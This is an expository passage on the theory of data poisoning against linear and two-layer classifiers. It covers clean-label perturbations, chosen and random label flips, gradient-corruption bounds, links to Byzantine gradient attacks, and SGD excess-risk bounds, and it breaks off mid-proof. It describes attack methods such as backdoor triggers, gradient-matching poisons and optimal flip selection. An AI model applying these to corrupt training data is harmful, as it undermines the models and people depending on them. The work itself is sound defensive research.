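# Data poisoning of linear and two-layer models: what can be proved about clean-label attacks and label flips

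## What the attacker may change, and what a guarantee must state

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes a machine learning system's training data so that the trained model makes mistakes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the attacker as controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. It dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that people who build large datasets collect material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, where an outsider can leave corrupted files for a crawler to pick up.

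Much of the theory concerns linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer, because these models are small enough that one can trace the effect of a changed example through every step of training.

### Models, losses and gradient descent

The task here is binary classification. Each training example is a pair (x, y), where the input x is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and the label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector w and an offset b, and predicts the sign of w · x + b. (Giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1 absorbs b into w, so the formulas below omit it.) A two-layer ReLU network computes m weighted sums of the input, replaces the negative ones by zero, and takes a weighted sum of what remains. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z). Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning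 Attacks*, write the network as

f(x) = (1/√m) · [a₁ max(0, w₁ · x) + … + a_m max(0, w_m · x)],

with m the width. In their analysis each outer weight a_s starts at +1 or −1 at random and stays there; training adjusts only the inner vectors w_s.

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The most natural choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so its population average is the probability of error. But it is flat almost everywhere, so it gives no direction in which to improve. Training therefore minimises a substitute that depends on the signed score z = y f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. Two such substitutes are the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which is used in support vector machines. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) distinguishes the expected risk, which is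 the average loss over the distribution the data come from, from the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n training examples. An attacker changes the empirical risk, but the victim cares about the expected risk. Many guarantees concern the excess risk, which is the expected loss on clean data minus the lowest expected loss that any model in the class achieves.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and subtracts η times the gradient from the current weights, where η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a single example or a small batch instead of the whole training set. Single-pass SGD uses every example once and stops after n updates. Theorists like this version because each clean example is a fresh draw, independent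 of the current weights, so its gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the expected risk. A poisoned example breaks this property, but it enters only one update, rather than the ten it would enter with ten passes over the data.

Consider one gradient step on the logistic loss with w = (0, 0), x = (0.6, 0.8), y = +1 and step size η = 0.5. The signed score is 0, the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693, and the slope of the loss at 0 is −1/2. The gradient with respect to w is the slope times y times x, which is (−0.3, −0.4), so the new weights are (0.15, 0.20). The score on this example rises to 0.25 and the loss falls to 0.576. If an attacker had first moved x to (0.7, 0.8) and kept the label, the new weights would be (0.175, 0.20), a distance of 0.025 from the clean result. If the attacker had kept x and flipped y, they would be (−0.15, −0.20), a distance of 0.5 from the clean result. The flip therefore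 moves the weights twenty times as far as the input change, which has length 0.1.

### Two meanings of "clean-label"

In a clean-label attack the labels stay correct, but researchers use the term for two different powers. Wang and colleagues' attacker changes an input x to x + δ, where δ is a vector of limited length, and leaves its label y unchanged. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021), the attacker adds new examples, each labelled by the true labelling rule, but cannot change the existing data. In a related attack, substitution, the attacker swaps existing examples for other correctly labelled ones. NIST's definition covers all of these, since it requires only that the attacker has no control over the labels. Its example is malware detection, where attackers add data by submitting files to a threat intelligence platform and antivirus software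 supplies the labels.

The word "correct" also means different things in the two cases. Blum and colleagues can define it exactly because they assume that some classifier in the class labels everything without error. They consider only this case because it is unclear how to define clean labels outside it. An attacker who perturbs inputs just keeps the original label, which remains believable only while δ is small. Goldblum and colleagues list "true" clean-label attacks as an open problem, since many published attacks allow perturbations big enough to see.

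An example adapted from Blum and colleagues shows the difference between moving training points and adding them. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, a classifier labels points inside an interval positive and all others negative, and the true label of every point is negative. The training set has negative examples at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The learning algorithm returns the longest open interval that contains no negative example, which is (0.5, 0.9), so it classifies a test point at 0.3 correctly. An attacker who may move each training point by up to 0.02 cannot change this result, because the gap around 0.3 can grow to at most 0.34, while the gap above it remains at least 0.36. But an attacker who may add a correctly labelled negative example at 0.7 can split the upper gap in half. The longest gap is then (0.2, 0.5), and the algorithm labels 0.3 positive.

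An algorithm can also withstand correctly labelled additions but fail when the attacker may move existing examples. Let the true positive region be [0.4, 0.6], and let the algorithm return the smallest closed interval that contains all positive examples. Correctly labelled additions can only widen this interval within the true region, so they never turn a right prediction into a wrong one. But an attacker who moves one positive example from 0.6 to 0.65 and keeps its label makes the algorithm wrongly classify 0.63 as positive. A bound against one kind of attack therefore does not imply a bound against the other, even when both are called "clean-label".

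### Label flips, random and chosen

A label flip reverses y and leaves x unchanged. In Wang and colleagues' model, each label flips independently with probability β, which resembles careless annotation more than sabotage, since a real attacker would choose which labels to flip. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how few chosen flips allow a linear classifier to fit the altered labels and also give one particular test point the label the attacker wants. Using their tool on a handwritten 0 from a dataset of pen strokes, they found that relabelling two of the thousands of training images as 4 is enough for the test image to be classified as a 4. Their definition requires only that such a classifier exist, not that a particular training algorithm would find it, because their attacker does not know the algorithm.

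A guarantee against chosen label flips also covers random ones if it allows for enough flips. If each of n = 60,000 training labels is flipped independently with probability β = 0.01, the number of flips averages 600 with a standard deviation of about 24, so a guarantee against any 700 flips covers nearly every outcome. A guarantee against random flips gives no comparable protection against chosen ones, because random flips are spread across both classes and the whole input space and partly cancel, whereas an attacker can place all 600 near one test point.

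Attackers also differ in what they want. An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to raise the overall error rate, and routine accuracy checks tend to reveal it. A targeted attack aims at chosen inputs. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who poisons the data so that the model approves their loan. In a backdoor attack, the model errs whenever a trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise. Goldblum and colleagues describe an image classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign had a small yellow sticker on it. A backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and the test inputs, in this case to put the sticker on the sign.

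### Measuring the amount of poison

Five quantities measure how much an attacker may do. The number of examples changed or added is k, and the poisoning fraction is ε = k/n. The per-example budget B is the length of the largest perturbation to any input, and the total budget S is the sum of the perturbation lengths over the whole training set, so S is at most kB. The flip rate β applies only to random label flips.

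Suppose a training set has 60,000 images, as many as in MNIST's training set (MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits). An attacker perturbs 1% of the images, each by a vector of norm 0.1, and leaves the labels unchanged.

| Quantity | Value in this scenario |
|---|---|
| n | 60,000 |
| k | 600 |
| ε | 0.01 |
| B | 0.1 |
| S | 600 × 0.1 = 60 |
| β | does not apply: no label changes |

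k and B together give a bound on S, but S does not determine k or B. For example, S = 60 could mean 30 images moved by 2 each or 60,000 images moved by 0.001 each. In the second case ε = 1, so any bound in terms of the poisoning fraction is useless. Replacement is harder to convert. If every input has length 1, no replacement moves an input by more than 2, so swapping 600 images for others of the same class gives B = 2 and S = 1,200 at worst. If the new images belong to the other class, the labels in those positions change too, and B and S no longer describe the attack. B and S have no meaning for added examples, so k is the natural measure there.

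A guarantee must also state which norm limits the change and how the inputs are scaled. Wang and colleagues measure δ by its Euclidean length. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, instead cap the change in each coordinate separately. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, which is 28 times what a Euclidean limit of 0.1 allows. A change of Euclidean length 0.1 is a tenth of the length of an image scaled to length 1, but only a hundredth of the length of an image with length 10.

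### Convex, Lipschitz and smooth losses

Proofs about gradient descent depend on the shape of the loss. The four standard properties, as *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) defines them for a function f and any two points u and v, are these:

- f is convex if f(u) ≥ f(v) + ∇f(v) · (u − v), so the graph never dips below any of its tangents.
- f is μ-strongly convex if it clears the tangent by at least (μ/2)‖u − v‖², so it curves upwards everywhere.
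- f is L-Lipschitz if |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖, which caps its slope.
- f is α-smooth if ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ α‖u − v‖, which caps how fast the slope changes.

In poisoning, L limits how strongly any single example can influence the weights, and α limits how much that influence changes when the attacker slightly perturbs the input.

The logistic loss has slope −1/(1 + e^z), which lies between −1 and 0, so L = 1. Its second derivative is largest at z = 0, where it equals 1/4, and *Boosting with the Logistic Loss is Consistent* (2013) uses this fact to obtain α = 1/4. The hinge loss is also convex and 1-Lipschitz, as *Statistical learning with Lipschitz and convex loss functions* (2018) notes, but it has a corner at z = 1, so no finite α works. When the score moves from 0.999 to 1.001, the slope of the hinge loss jumps from −1 to 0, while the slope of the logistic loss changes by at most 0.0005.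 *Error bounds for sparse classifiers in high-dimensions* (2018) smooths the corner so that it can use methods that need smoothness, but this introduces a constant that grows without limit as the smoothed loss approaches the hinge loss. Sosnin and colleagues choose the hinge loss because its straight pieces fit easily into the optimisation problem they solve. Two guarantees for "a linear classifier" may therefore concern different losses, for reasons that have more to do with the proof than with the application.

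These constants describe the loss as a function of the score. If a linear model's inputs have length at most R, the logistic loss is R-Lipschitz and (R²/4)-smooth as a function of the weights. Increasing R from 1 to 10 therefore increases the smoothness constant from 0.25 to 25.

The logistic loss is not strongly convex, since it flattens out as the score grows. Adding a penalty λ‖w‖² makes it 2λ-strongly convex in the weights (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014, *Understanding Machine Learning*), so changing one example moves the exact minimiser only a distance of order 1/(λn). In a two-layer network, the loss is still convex in the score, but the score is not linear in the inner weights, so the loss is not convex in the weights and proofs need a different method.

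### The terms of a guarantee

A guarantee against poisoning must specify six things: what the attacker may change, how much, what the attacker knows, which training algorithm runs, which error the guarantee bounds, and in what sense the bound holds. The four lines of work introduced so far differ on nearly all of these.

| | Wang and colleagues, on networks | Blum and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Sosnin and colleagues |
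|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | inputs perturbed, or labels flipped at random | correctly labelled examples added | chosen labels flipped | inputs or labels altered within limits, or whole examples replaced |
| How much | B and S, or β | unlimited, or at most k examples | the smallest sufficient number is the result | at most k examples |
| Attacker's knowledge | the clean data, but not the algorithm's random choices | the training set, the true labelling rule and the test point | only the class of classifiers | everything, including the random seed |
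| Algorithm | single-pass SGD, logistic loss | differs by theorem | unspecified | SGD in a fixed order, hinge loss |
| Error | error rate, averaged over the run | share of test points open to attack | prediction on one test point | any chosen measure, such as test errors |
| Sense | with high probability | with high probability | for one dataset | for one dataset and one seed |

NIST classifies attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know the data, the architecture and the training settings, black-box attackers know little or nothing, and grey-box attackers fall in between. A bound that holds against a better-informed attacker also holds against a less-informed one with the same budget. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the clean data and unlimited computing power but does not know the random choices made in training, so publishing the random seed in advance violates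 their assumptions.

Whether a guarantee is useful can depend on which kind of error it bounds. If the algorithm that picks the longest empty interval is given 1,000 negative examples spread at random, the longest gap usually covers less than 1% of the line. Added examples can only divide gaps, so the error rate then stays below 1% whatever the attacker adds. But the attacker can decide which gap ends up longest, so every test point outside the training set is open to attack. Blum and colleagues' attackable rate, the probability that the attacker could have caused the algorithm to misclassify a random test point, is therefore 100%. The bound on the error rate may satisfy a bank concerned with average losses, but it doesn't protect a bank facing one determined applicant.

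A guarantee must also state which model it covers. For linear models, Wang and colleagues bound the loss of the average of all the weight vectors SGD passes through. For networks, they bound the error rate averaged over the successive networks in training. Neither bound covers the final weights, which most people would deploy.

A guarantee must state the sense in which its bound holds. A bound in expectation limits the mean over random training sets and the algorithm's random choices, so individual runs may be worse. If the mean excess risk is at most 0.01, for example, the chance that it reaches 0.1 can still be as high as 10%. A high-probability bound limits the error in all but a fraction p of cases. Lowering p often increases the bound only slightly, because p tends to enter through a logarithm. In one of Wang and colleagues' bounds, the term containing p is ln(24n/p), which for n = 60,000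 rises only from 17.2 to 21.1 when p falls from 5% to 0.1%.

Sosnin and colleagues certify a single training run rather than an average over datasets or seeds. They fix the dataset, the initial weights and the order of the examples, then ask what the worst permitted poisoning could do to that run. Retraining with another seed therefore requires a new certificate. They call a method sound if every guarantee it issues is true, and complete if it also finds every true guarantee. A sound but incomplete method can fail to certify a safe model, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of danger.

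## From changed examples to changed gradients

SGD uses a training example only through its gradient, so an attacker who changes the data can affect the weights only by changing gradients. Bounding the damage therefore starts with bounding the gradient corruption ζ, the poisoned example's gradient minus the clean example's gradient at the same weights.

### Perturbed inputs

For a linear classifier with loss ℓ, the gradient on an example (x, y) is ℓ′(y w · x) y x, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at the current score. Moving x to x + δ changes this expression in two places. It changes the input, and it also changes the score, which changes the slope. Adding and subtracting ℓ′(y w · (x + δ)) y x separates the two effects:

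ζ = [ℓ′(y w · (x + δ)) − ℓ′(y w · x)] y x + ℓ′(y w · (x + δ)) y δ.

The first term needs smoothness. If ‖w‖ ≤ D, the score moves by at most D‖δ‖, so the slope of an α-smooth loss changes by at most αD‖δ‖. Multiplying by an input of length at most R gives αDR‖δ‖. The second term needs only the Lipschitz condition: the slope is at most L in size, so the term is at most L‖δ‖. Together they give

‖ζ‖ ≤ (αDR + L)‖δ‖,

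which is Proposition 2.1 of Wang and colleagues. Their version of SGD enforces the limit D by projection, which means that after each step it moves the weights back to the nearest point of the allowed set. Anyone who trains without projection needs another reason to believe that the weights stay below D.

The logistic loss has α = 1/4 and L = 1. With D = 5 and R = 1, the factor is 0.25 × 5 × 1 + 1 = 2.25, so a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the gradient by at most 0.225. If an attacker moves 600 of 60,000 images by 0.1 each (S = 60), the corruptions in one pass sum to at most 135.

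Real changes are usually smaller. When w = (0, 5), x = (1, 0), y = +1 and δ = (0, −0.1), the clean gradient is (−0.5, 0). The perturbation lowers the score from 0 to −0.5 and changes the gradient to (−0.622, 0.062), so ζ has length 0.137. The bound is loose partly because its two constants are reached at different scores. The slope changes fastest at score 0, where its size is 1/2. Its size approaches 1 only on badly misclassified examples, where it hardly changes. If s is the size of the slope, the second derivative is s(1 − s). With ‖w‖ = 5 and ‖x‖ = 1, the length of ζ is therefore at most about 5s(1 − s) + s times the length of δ for very small perturbations. This factor is largest at s = 0.6, where it equals 1.8.

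### Flipped labels

For a label flip under the logistic loss, the size of the corruption doesn't depend on the weights at all. Since 1 + e^z = e^z (1 + e^(−z)), taking logarithms gives

ℓ(−z) − ℓ(z) = z.

Flipping an example's label adds z = y w · x to its loss. The gradient of this term with respect to w is ζ = y x, so ‖ζ‖ = ‖x‖.

The weights determine only how this total divides between the clean and flipped gradients. On a unit-length input with score 3, the clean gradient has length 0.047 and the flipped gradient has length 0.953 in the opposite direction. At score −3 the lengths swap, so the flip mainly removes a gradient that would have corrected a mistake.

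With D = 5 and R = 1, a perturbation must have length at least 1/2.25 ≈ 0.44 to change the gradient of a unit-length input as much as a label flip does. Flipping the labels of 600 unit-length images gives corruptions that sum to exactly 600, while moving each image by 0.1 gives a sum of at most 135.

### The poisoned gradient oracle

Both attacks now have the same form, a clean gradient plus an error of limited length. Wang and colleagues turn this into a definition. A first-order oracle is an abstract source of gradients: the training algorithm submits weights w and receives a vector. A poisoned stochastic first-order oracle for a function F returns

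g̃(w) = ĝ(w) + ζ.

Here ĝ(w) is a random vector whose mean squared length is at most G². Its mean is the gradient of F at w, or a subgradient if F has a corner there. A subgradient is the slope of a line that touches F from below. The corruption ζ can be any vector of length at most Z.

For a linear model, F is the expected risk and ĝ is the gradient on a fresh clean example. Under the logistic loss, we can take G = R. Z is (αDR + L)B for perturbations with per-example budget B, and R for label flips. An unchanged example has ζ = 0. Wang and colleagues' convergence theorem for SGD therefore depends on the attack only through Z and the sum of the lengths ‖ζ‖.

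The oracle is in one respect a stronger opponent than a data poisoner, because it can choose ζ after seeing the current weights and point it in any direction. But the condition on the mean of ĝ relies on the current weights being independent of the example in use. An attacker who sees the whole dataset before training, as Wang and colleagues allow, can choose the perturbation of the first example based on the hundredth. The weights at step 100 then depend on the hundredth example, and its clean gradient may be biased. The definition therefore directly covers an attacker who perturbs each example without knowing the later ones, but extending it to an attacker who sees the whole dataset first requires a further argument.

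### Where the bound fails

The hinge loss has no finite α, so the bound does not apply to it. If ‖w‖ = 5, a perturbation of length 0.0004 along w can move the score across the corner, from 0.999 to 1.001. The length of the gradient on a unit-length input then drops from 1 to 0, a change 2,500 times the length of the perturbation.

The corruption is still bounded, because the slope of the hinge loss stays between −1 and 0, which gives ‖ζ‖ ≤ R + ‖δ‖. One can use this bound in the oracle, but the total then depends mostly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on how far each one moved. If the attacker moves all 60,000 images by 0.001, S is again 60 and the logistic bound on the total is again 135, but the hinge bound is about 60,000, which is too large to be useful. The hinge bound is also pessimistic, since only examples near the corner can change their gradients so abruptly.

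The squared loss ½(1 − z)² has the opposite problem. It is smooth, with α = 1, but its slope z − 1 grows without limit. For this loss

ζ = (w · δ) x + (w · (x + δ) − y) δ,

and both terms can grow in proportion to ‖w‖. Without a limit on the weights, no constant times ‖δ‖ bounds the corruption. With the limit D, the slope at the perturbed point is at most 1 + D(R + ‖δ‖), which gives a finite but large factor.

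| Loss (D = 5, R = 1) | Change in gradient when an input moves by 0.1 | Change when the label of a unit-length input flips |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | at most 0.225 | exactly 1 |
| Hinge | at most 1.1 | 2 if the score is between −1 and 1, otherwise 1 |
| Squared | at most 1.15 | exactly 2 |

In a two-layer ReLU network, a small change to an input can cause a much larger change in the gradient, even if the loss is smooth. The gradient for a hidden unit's weights w_s contains the input x only if w_s · x is positive. A tiny perturbation δ that changes this sign switches the unit on or off, and that unit's part of the gradient jumps by |ℓ′|‖x‖/√m. If a share q of the units switch, the combined jump has length |ℓ′|‖x‖√q. At random Gaussian initialisation, q is the angle between the old and new inputs divided by π. Shifting a unit-length input sideways by 0.1 switches about 3.2% of the units,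 so √q is 0.18. Shifting it by 0.001 switches about 0.03%, so √q is 0.018, which is 18 times the length of the shift. The change in the gradient therefore shrinks like √‖δ‖, and no bound proportional to ‖δ‖ can hold for all small perturbations. Wang and colleagues handle perturbed inputs to networks by comparing clean and poisoned losses instead of gradients.

Label flips don't have this problem, because the logistic identity holds for any score. In a network with output f(x), flipping a label changes the gradient by y∇f(x). For the two-layer network, the length of this change is ‖x‖ times the square root of the fraction of units that are active. This is about 0.71‖x‖ at initialisation and never more than ‖x‖.

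### Whether data can produce any gradient

Every changed example gives a changed gradient, but some changed gradients can't be produced by any example. Under the logistic loss, the gradient on a single example is a multiple of its input, so an attacker who wants a gradient in a given direction must use an input along that line. Suppose the weight vector w has length 5. A unit-length input in the direction of w with label −1 gives a gradient of length 0.993 in that direction, and longer inputs give longer gradients. A gradient in the direction −w, which would push the weights further the way they already point, requires an example that the model already classifies correctly. As that example's input gets longer, the multiplier eventually shrinks faster than the input grows, so no single example can give a gradient longer than 0.056 in that direction, while an attacker who can send gradients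 directly has no such limit.

Direct control of gradients is a standard threat in distributed learning, where many workers compute gradients on their own data and send them to a server. Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything at all. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, compare the models that the two kinds of attacker can eventually reach, rather than single steps. In their setting each user trains a local model, and a penalty ties it to a shared global model. They assume that:

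- each user's loss is convex and the learning rate is constant;
- a user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the local model they prefer, whatever the others supply (they prove this for linear and logistic regression).

Under these conditions, a gradient attack whose gradients converge can bring the global model to a given target if and only if poisoned data can bring the model arbitrarily close to that target. To turn gradients into data, the attacker first finds a fixed local model that would produce nearly the same final gradient, then labels data according to that model until training recovers it.

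This equivalence concerns which models an attacker can reach, and reaching them may take a great many examples. In linear regression a single example is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users N and its label in proportion to N². Farhadkhani and colleagues note that an outlier check could catch such an example, and that about N² examples of ordinary size would have the same effect. In an experiment on MNIST, they targeted a model that classifies every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, and they report an effective attack with 2,000 crafted examples against 60,000 honest ones. The crafted images were random pictures moved close to the classifier's decision boundaries, so this was not a clean-label attack in either sense. In the gradient version of the experiment, a different penalty capped the length of the gradient any user could send, and the attack failed.

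The theorem does not cover deep networks, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, which makes "the preferred model" ambiguous. The theory still essentially applies to a linear last layer on fixed features, if the attacker can find inputs with the features the attack needs.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested the non-convex case. At each training step they computed a malicious gradient and then searched for images whose gradients were close to it. A matching image may not exist, because a colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical network. With plain SGD and 1% poisoned data, their strongest attack made three of four runs diverge. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step,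 20% poisoned data lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 62.1%. Malicious gradients sent directly lowered it to about 10%, even when they made up only 1% of the gradients. Their attacker reads the current weights and makes new poison at every step, which someone who uploads files once can't do.

An attacker with a narrower aim needs to match only one useful gradient direction. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) perturbs a small fraction of the training images almost imperceptibly, so that their gradients align with a gradient that would move the model toward misclassifying a chosen test image. The attack worked on deep networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large image dataset.

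Later theory separates the two threats again. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) studies servers that combine gradients by a robust rule instead of averaging them, while honest workers draw fresh data at every step. Expected risk in that setting is comparable under both threats, according to *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 paper instead fixes the training sets in advance and measures stability, meaning how much the loss on any test point can change when one honest training example changes.

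Suppose f of n workers are bad and the aggregation rule averages the n − f gradients with the least spread. For convex losses, poisoned data then worsen stability by an amount of order f/(n − f), while Byzantine workers can worsen it by at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) once f reaches n/3. For n = 15 and f = 7, these expressions are 0.88 and 2.6. The gap arises because poisoned gradients are still gradients of a smooth loss on data chosen beforehand, while Byzantine workers can watch the training and react to a single changed example. It is not known whether the gap is more than a constant factor when f is below n/3. The gap gives users of the oracle a reason to expect that a bound against adaptive corruption may overstate what a fixed poisoned dataset can do.

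### When only labels may change

An attacker who can only flip labels has far fewer gradients to choose from. In binary logistic regression, each flip adds the vector y x to the sum of the gradients, and the attacker can't control that vector's length or direction. If the attacker can relabel ten examples, the total change to the sum at a given step can take at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values.

An attacker who wants the poisoned gradient to point away from the clean gradient g can then easily find the best flips for one step. Flipping an example's label changes the poisoned gradient's inner product with g in proportion to y g · x, so the attacker flips the examples where y g · x is most negative, up to the budget. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, prove that the multi-class version of this rule is optimal for a single step when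 the server averages gradients. They don't show that repeating it does the most harm over a whole training run.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips. For a fixed number of flips, the attack was often stronger when the attacker could pick from a larger pool of examples. On two-layer networks trained with either of two robust rules, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, the flips did nearly as much damage as an established attack that sends malicious gradients directly. This attacker also reads the current weights and chooses new labels each round, so the same image can have different labels in different rounds. The results therefore don't show how much harm one fixed set of flipped labels would do.

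*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) reports that plain averaging can defend against bad labels better than robust aggregation rules when workers hold different kinds of data. The flip identity may explain why. A wrong label changes a gradient by a limited amount, so averaging already limits the damage, while a rule that discards unusual gradients may also discard those of honest workers with unusual data.

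## Bounding the damage to a linear model

An error in the gradient at step 10 changes the weights at step 11 and therefore every later gradient. For convex losses, the effects of such errors add up but don't compound, so the sum of the errors' norms, Σ‖ζ‖, is enough to bound the harm to the trained model.

### The bound for SGD

Theorem 2.2 of Wang and colleagues covers any convex expected risk F over weight vectors of length at most D. SGD makes T calls to the poisoned oracle with step size η = D/(√T(G + Z)) and returns w̄, the average of its T weight vectors. If w* is the best weight vector in the allowed set, then

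E[F(w̄)] − F(w*) ≤ 5D(G + Z)/(2√T) + 2D · Σ‖ζ‖/T.

G bounds the root mean square length of the clean stochastic gradient, and Z is the largest corruption. In single-pass training, T = n. The first term is mostly the usual error from learning on a finite random sample, and the second is the error added by the poison.

The proof tracks the distance from the current weights w_t to w*. Projection onto the allowed set never increases this distance, so after a step along the poisoned gradient g̃_t,

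‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η g̃_t · (w_t − w*) + η²‖g̃_t‖².

Rearranging, and writing g̃_t as the clean gradient ĝ_t plus ζ_t, gives

ĝ_t · (w_t − w*) ≤ (‖w_t − w*‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − w*‖²)/(2η) + (η/2)‖g̃_t‖² − ζ_t · (w_t − w*).

Now add this up over all T steps, divide by T and take the mean. Each part on the right has a simple bound:

- The squared distances cancel except for the first and last. Two allowed weight vectors are at most 2D apart, so at most (2D)²/(2ηT) = 2D(G + Z)/√T remains.
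- The mean squared length of g̃_t is at most (G + Z)², so the middle part contributes at most D(G + Z)/(2√T).
- The corruption part contributes at most 2D‖ζ_t‖ per step, or 2D · Σ‖ζ‖/T on average.

By convexity, the mean of ĝ_t · (w_t − w*) on the left-hand side is at least the mean of F(w_t) − F(w*). Convexity also implies that the risk of the average weights is at most the average of the risks, which completes the proof.

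The step size η doesn't appear in the corruption term because smaller steps reduce the harm from each poisoned update but slow the clean updates by the same factor. A bad guess for Z when setting η therefore affects only the first term.

Take D = G = Z = 1 and T = 10,000. The first term is then 0.05.

| Total corruption Σ‖ζ‖ | Second term | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
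| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.05 |

The bound in the last row is useless because the excess risk can't exceed 2 under any attack. With G = 1, the risk changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and no two allowed weight vectors are more than 2 apart. In the first row, Σ‖ζ‖ equals √T, and the poison adds less to the bound than the sampling noise does. Wang and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that total corruption of order √n adds no significant excess risk.

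If the attacker corrupts a constant share of the data, however, Σ‖ζ‖ grows in proportion to T and the second term stops shrinking. With an average corruption of 0.1 per step, the bound is 0.25 after 10,000 steps, 0.205 after a million and 0.2005 after a hundred million. It approaches 0.2, which is 2D times the average corruption.

If an attacker moves 600 of 60,000 unit-length images by 0.1 each, the logistic loss with D = 5 gives Z = 0.225 and Σ‖ζ‖ ≤ 135. The bound's two terms are then 0.063 and 0.023, the second of which comes from the poison. A model with all weights at zero has a logistic loss of 0.693, so a bound of 0.085 is informative. The poison's term stays below 0.1 in this setting only if the total budget S is below about 267, an average of 0.0044 over all 60,000 images. The bound depends strongly on the limit D, because D enters both the distance 2D and the conversion from perturbations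 to gradients. Doubling D from 5 to 10 raises the poison's term from 22.5 · S/n to 70 · S/n.

### What the attacker may know about later examples

*Differentially Private Optimization with Sparse Gradients* (2024) proves an inequality like the one used above. It applies to SGD with any biased source of gradients and holds in every run. Only the final step, from the clean gradient ĝ_t to the gradient of F, needs an average over random draws, and that step fails if the attacker sees later examples in advance.

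*Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (2026) explicitly bars the attacker from using future randomness, though the attacker may use the past and the current clean gradient. The attacker may replace up to k of the T gradients with vectors of any length. The algorithm limits the damage by clipping, which shortens every gradient longer than a threshold. When the clean gradients have noise of variance σ², the threshold grows like σ√(T/k), so k corrupted gradients can contribute a total of about σ√(kT). Dividing by T gives damage of order σ√(k/T).

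If an attacker replaces a fixed 1% of the gradients, more data again doesn't reduce the damage below a floor, which scales with √0.01 = 0.1 instead of 0.01. But the theorem needs no limit on the corruption, covers the final weights instead of the average, and holds with high probability. The learner must know k in advance. The constants are also large. For k = 100, T = 10,000, a 5% failure probability and all scale parameters equal to 1, the bound is about 37.

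### No algorithm avoids the linear cost

Theorem 2.3 of Wang and colleagues gives a lower bound of the same form. For some function on [−1, 1] and some oracle with G = Z = 1, every algorithm that calls the oracle T times has excess risk of order at least 1/√T + Σ‖ζ‖/T.

An example with two linear risks explains the second part. Let the true risk be either cw or −cw, with w between −1 and 1. The clean gradient is then c or −c, respectively. An attacker who may corrupt each gradient by c can make both of them 0. The learner receives the same gradients in both cases, so it returns the same w. Its excess risk is c(1 + w) in the first case and c(1 − w) in the second. These add up to 2c, so at least one is c or more, however much data the learner has. Theorem 2.2 gives a floor of 2c here, twice the lower bound from this example.

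The 1/√T part arises even without an attacker. If every gradient is +1 or −1 and their mean is either 1/√T or −1/√T, then T draws are too few to tell reliably which mean is correct, and a wrong guess increases the loss by about 2/√T.

Perturbed inputs with correct labels can produce the same ambiguity. Suppose every example in one population is the input 0.1 with label +1, and every example in another is the input −0.1 with label +1. An attacker moves each input by 0.1, to 0, so the learner receives n copies of the input 0 with label +1 from either population. A linear classifier without an offset that classifies one population correctly misclassifies the other. For the logistic loss with weights in [−1, 1], the excess risk on the worse of the two populations is at least 0.049, compared with the lower bound of 0.205 in Theorem 2.2.

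This attack succeeds because all the data lie within 0.1 of the decision boundary and the attacker moves every input by that amount. Theorem 2.3 therefore rules out only a better bound that holds for all convex problems. It doesn't imply that a perturbation of 0.1 is equally harmful on data with a wide gap between the classes.

### How far the weights can move

A bound on excess risk doesn't limit how much an attack can change the prediction on one chosen input. Strong convexity helps because it limits how far the attack can move the weights.

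Suppose the training objective is μ-strongly convex and the gradient of every example's loss has length at most L. Let ŵ be the minimiser on the clean data, and let the attacker replace k of the n examples. At ŵ the clean gradients and the penalty sum to zero. Each replacement changes the sum by at most 2L, so the average gradient of the poisoned objective at ŵ has length at most 2Lk/n. In a μ-strongly convex function, the gradient at any point is at least μ times as long as the distance to the minimiser. The minimiser therefore moves by at most

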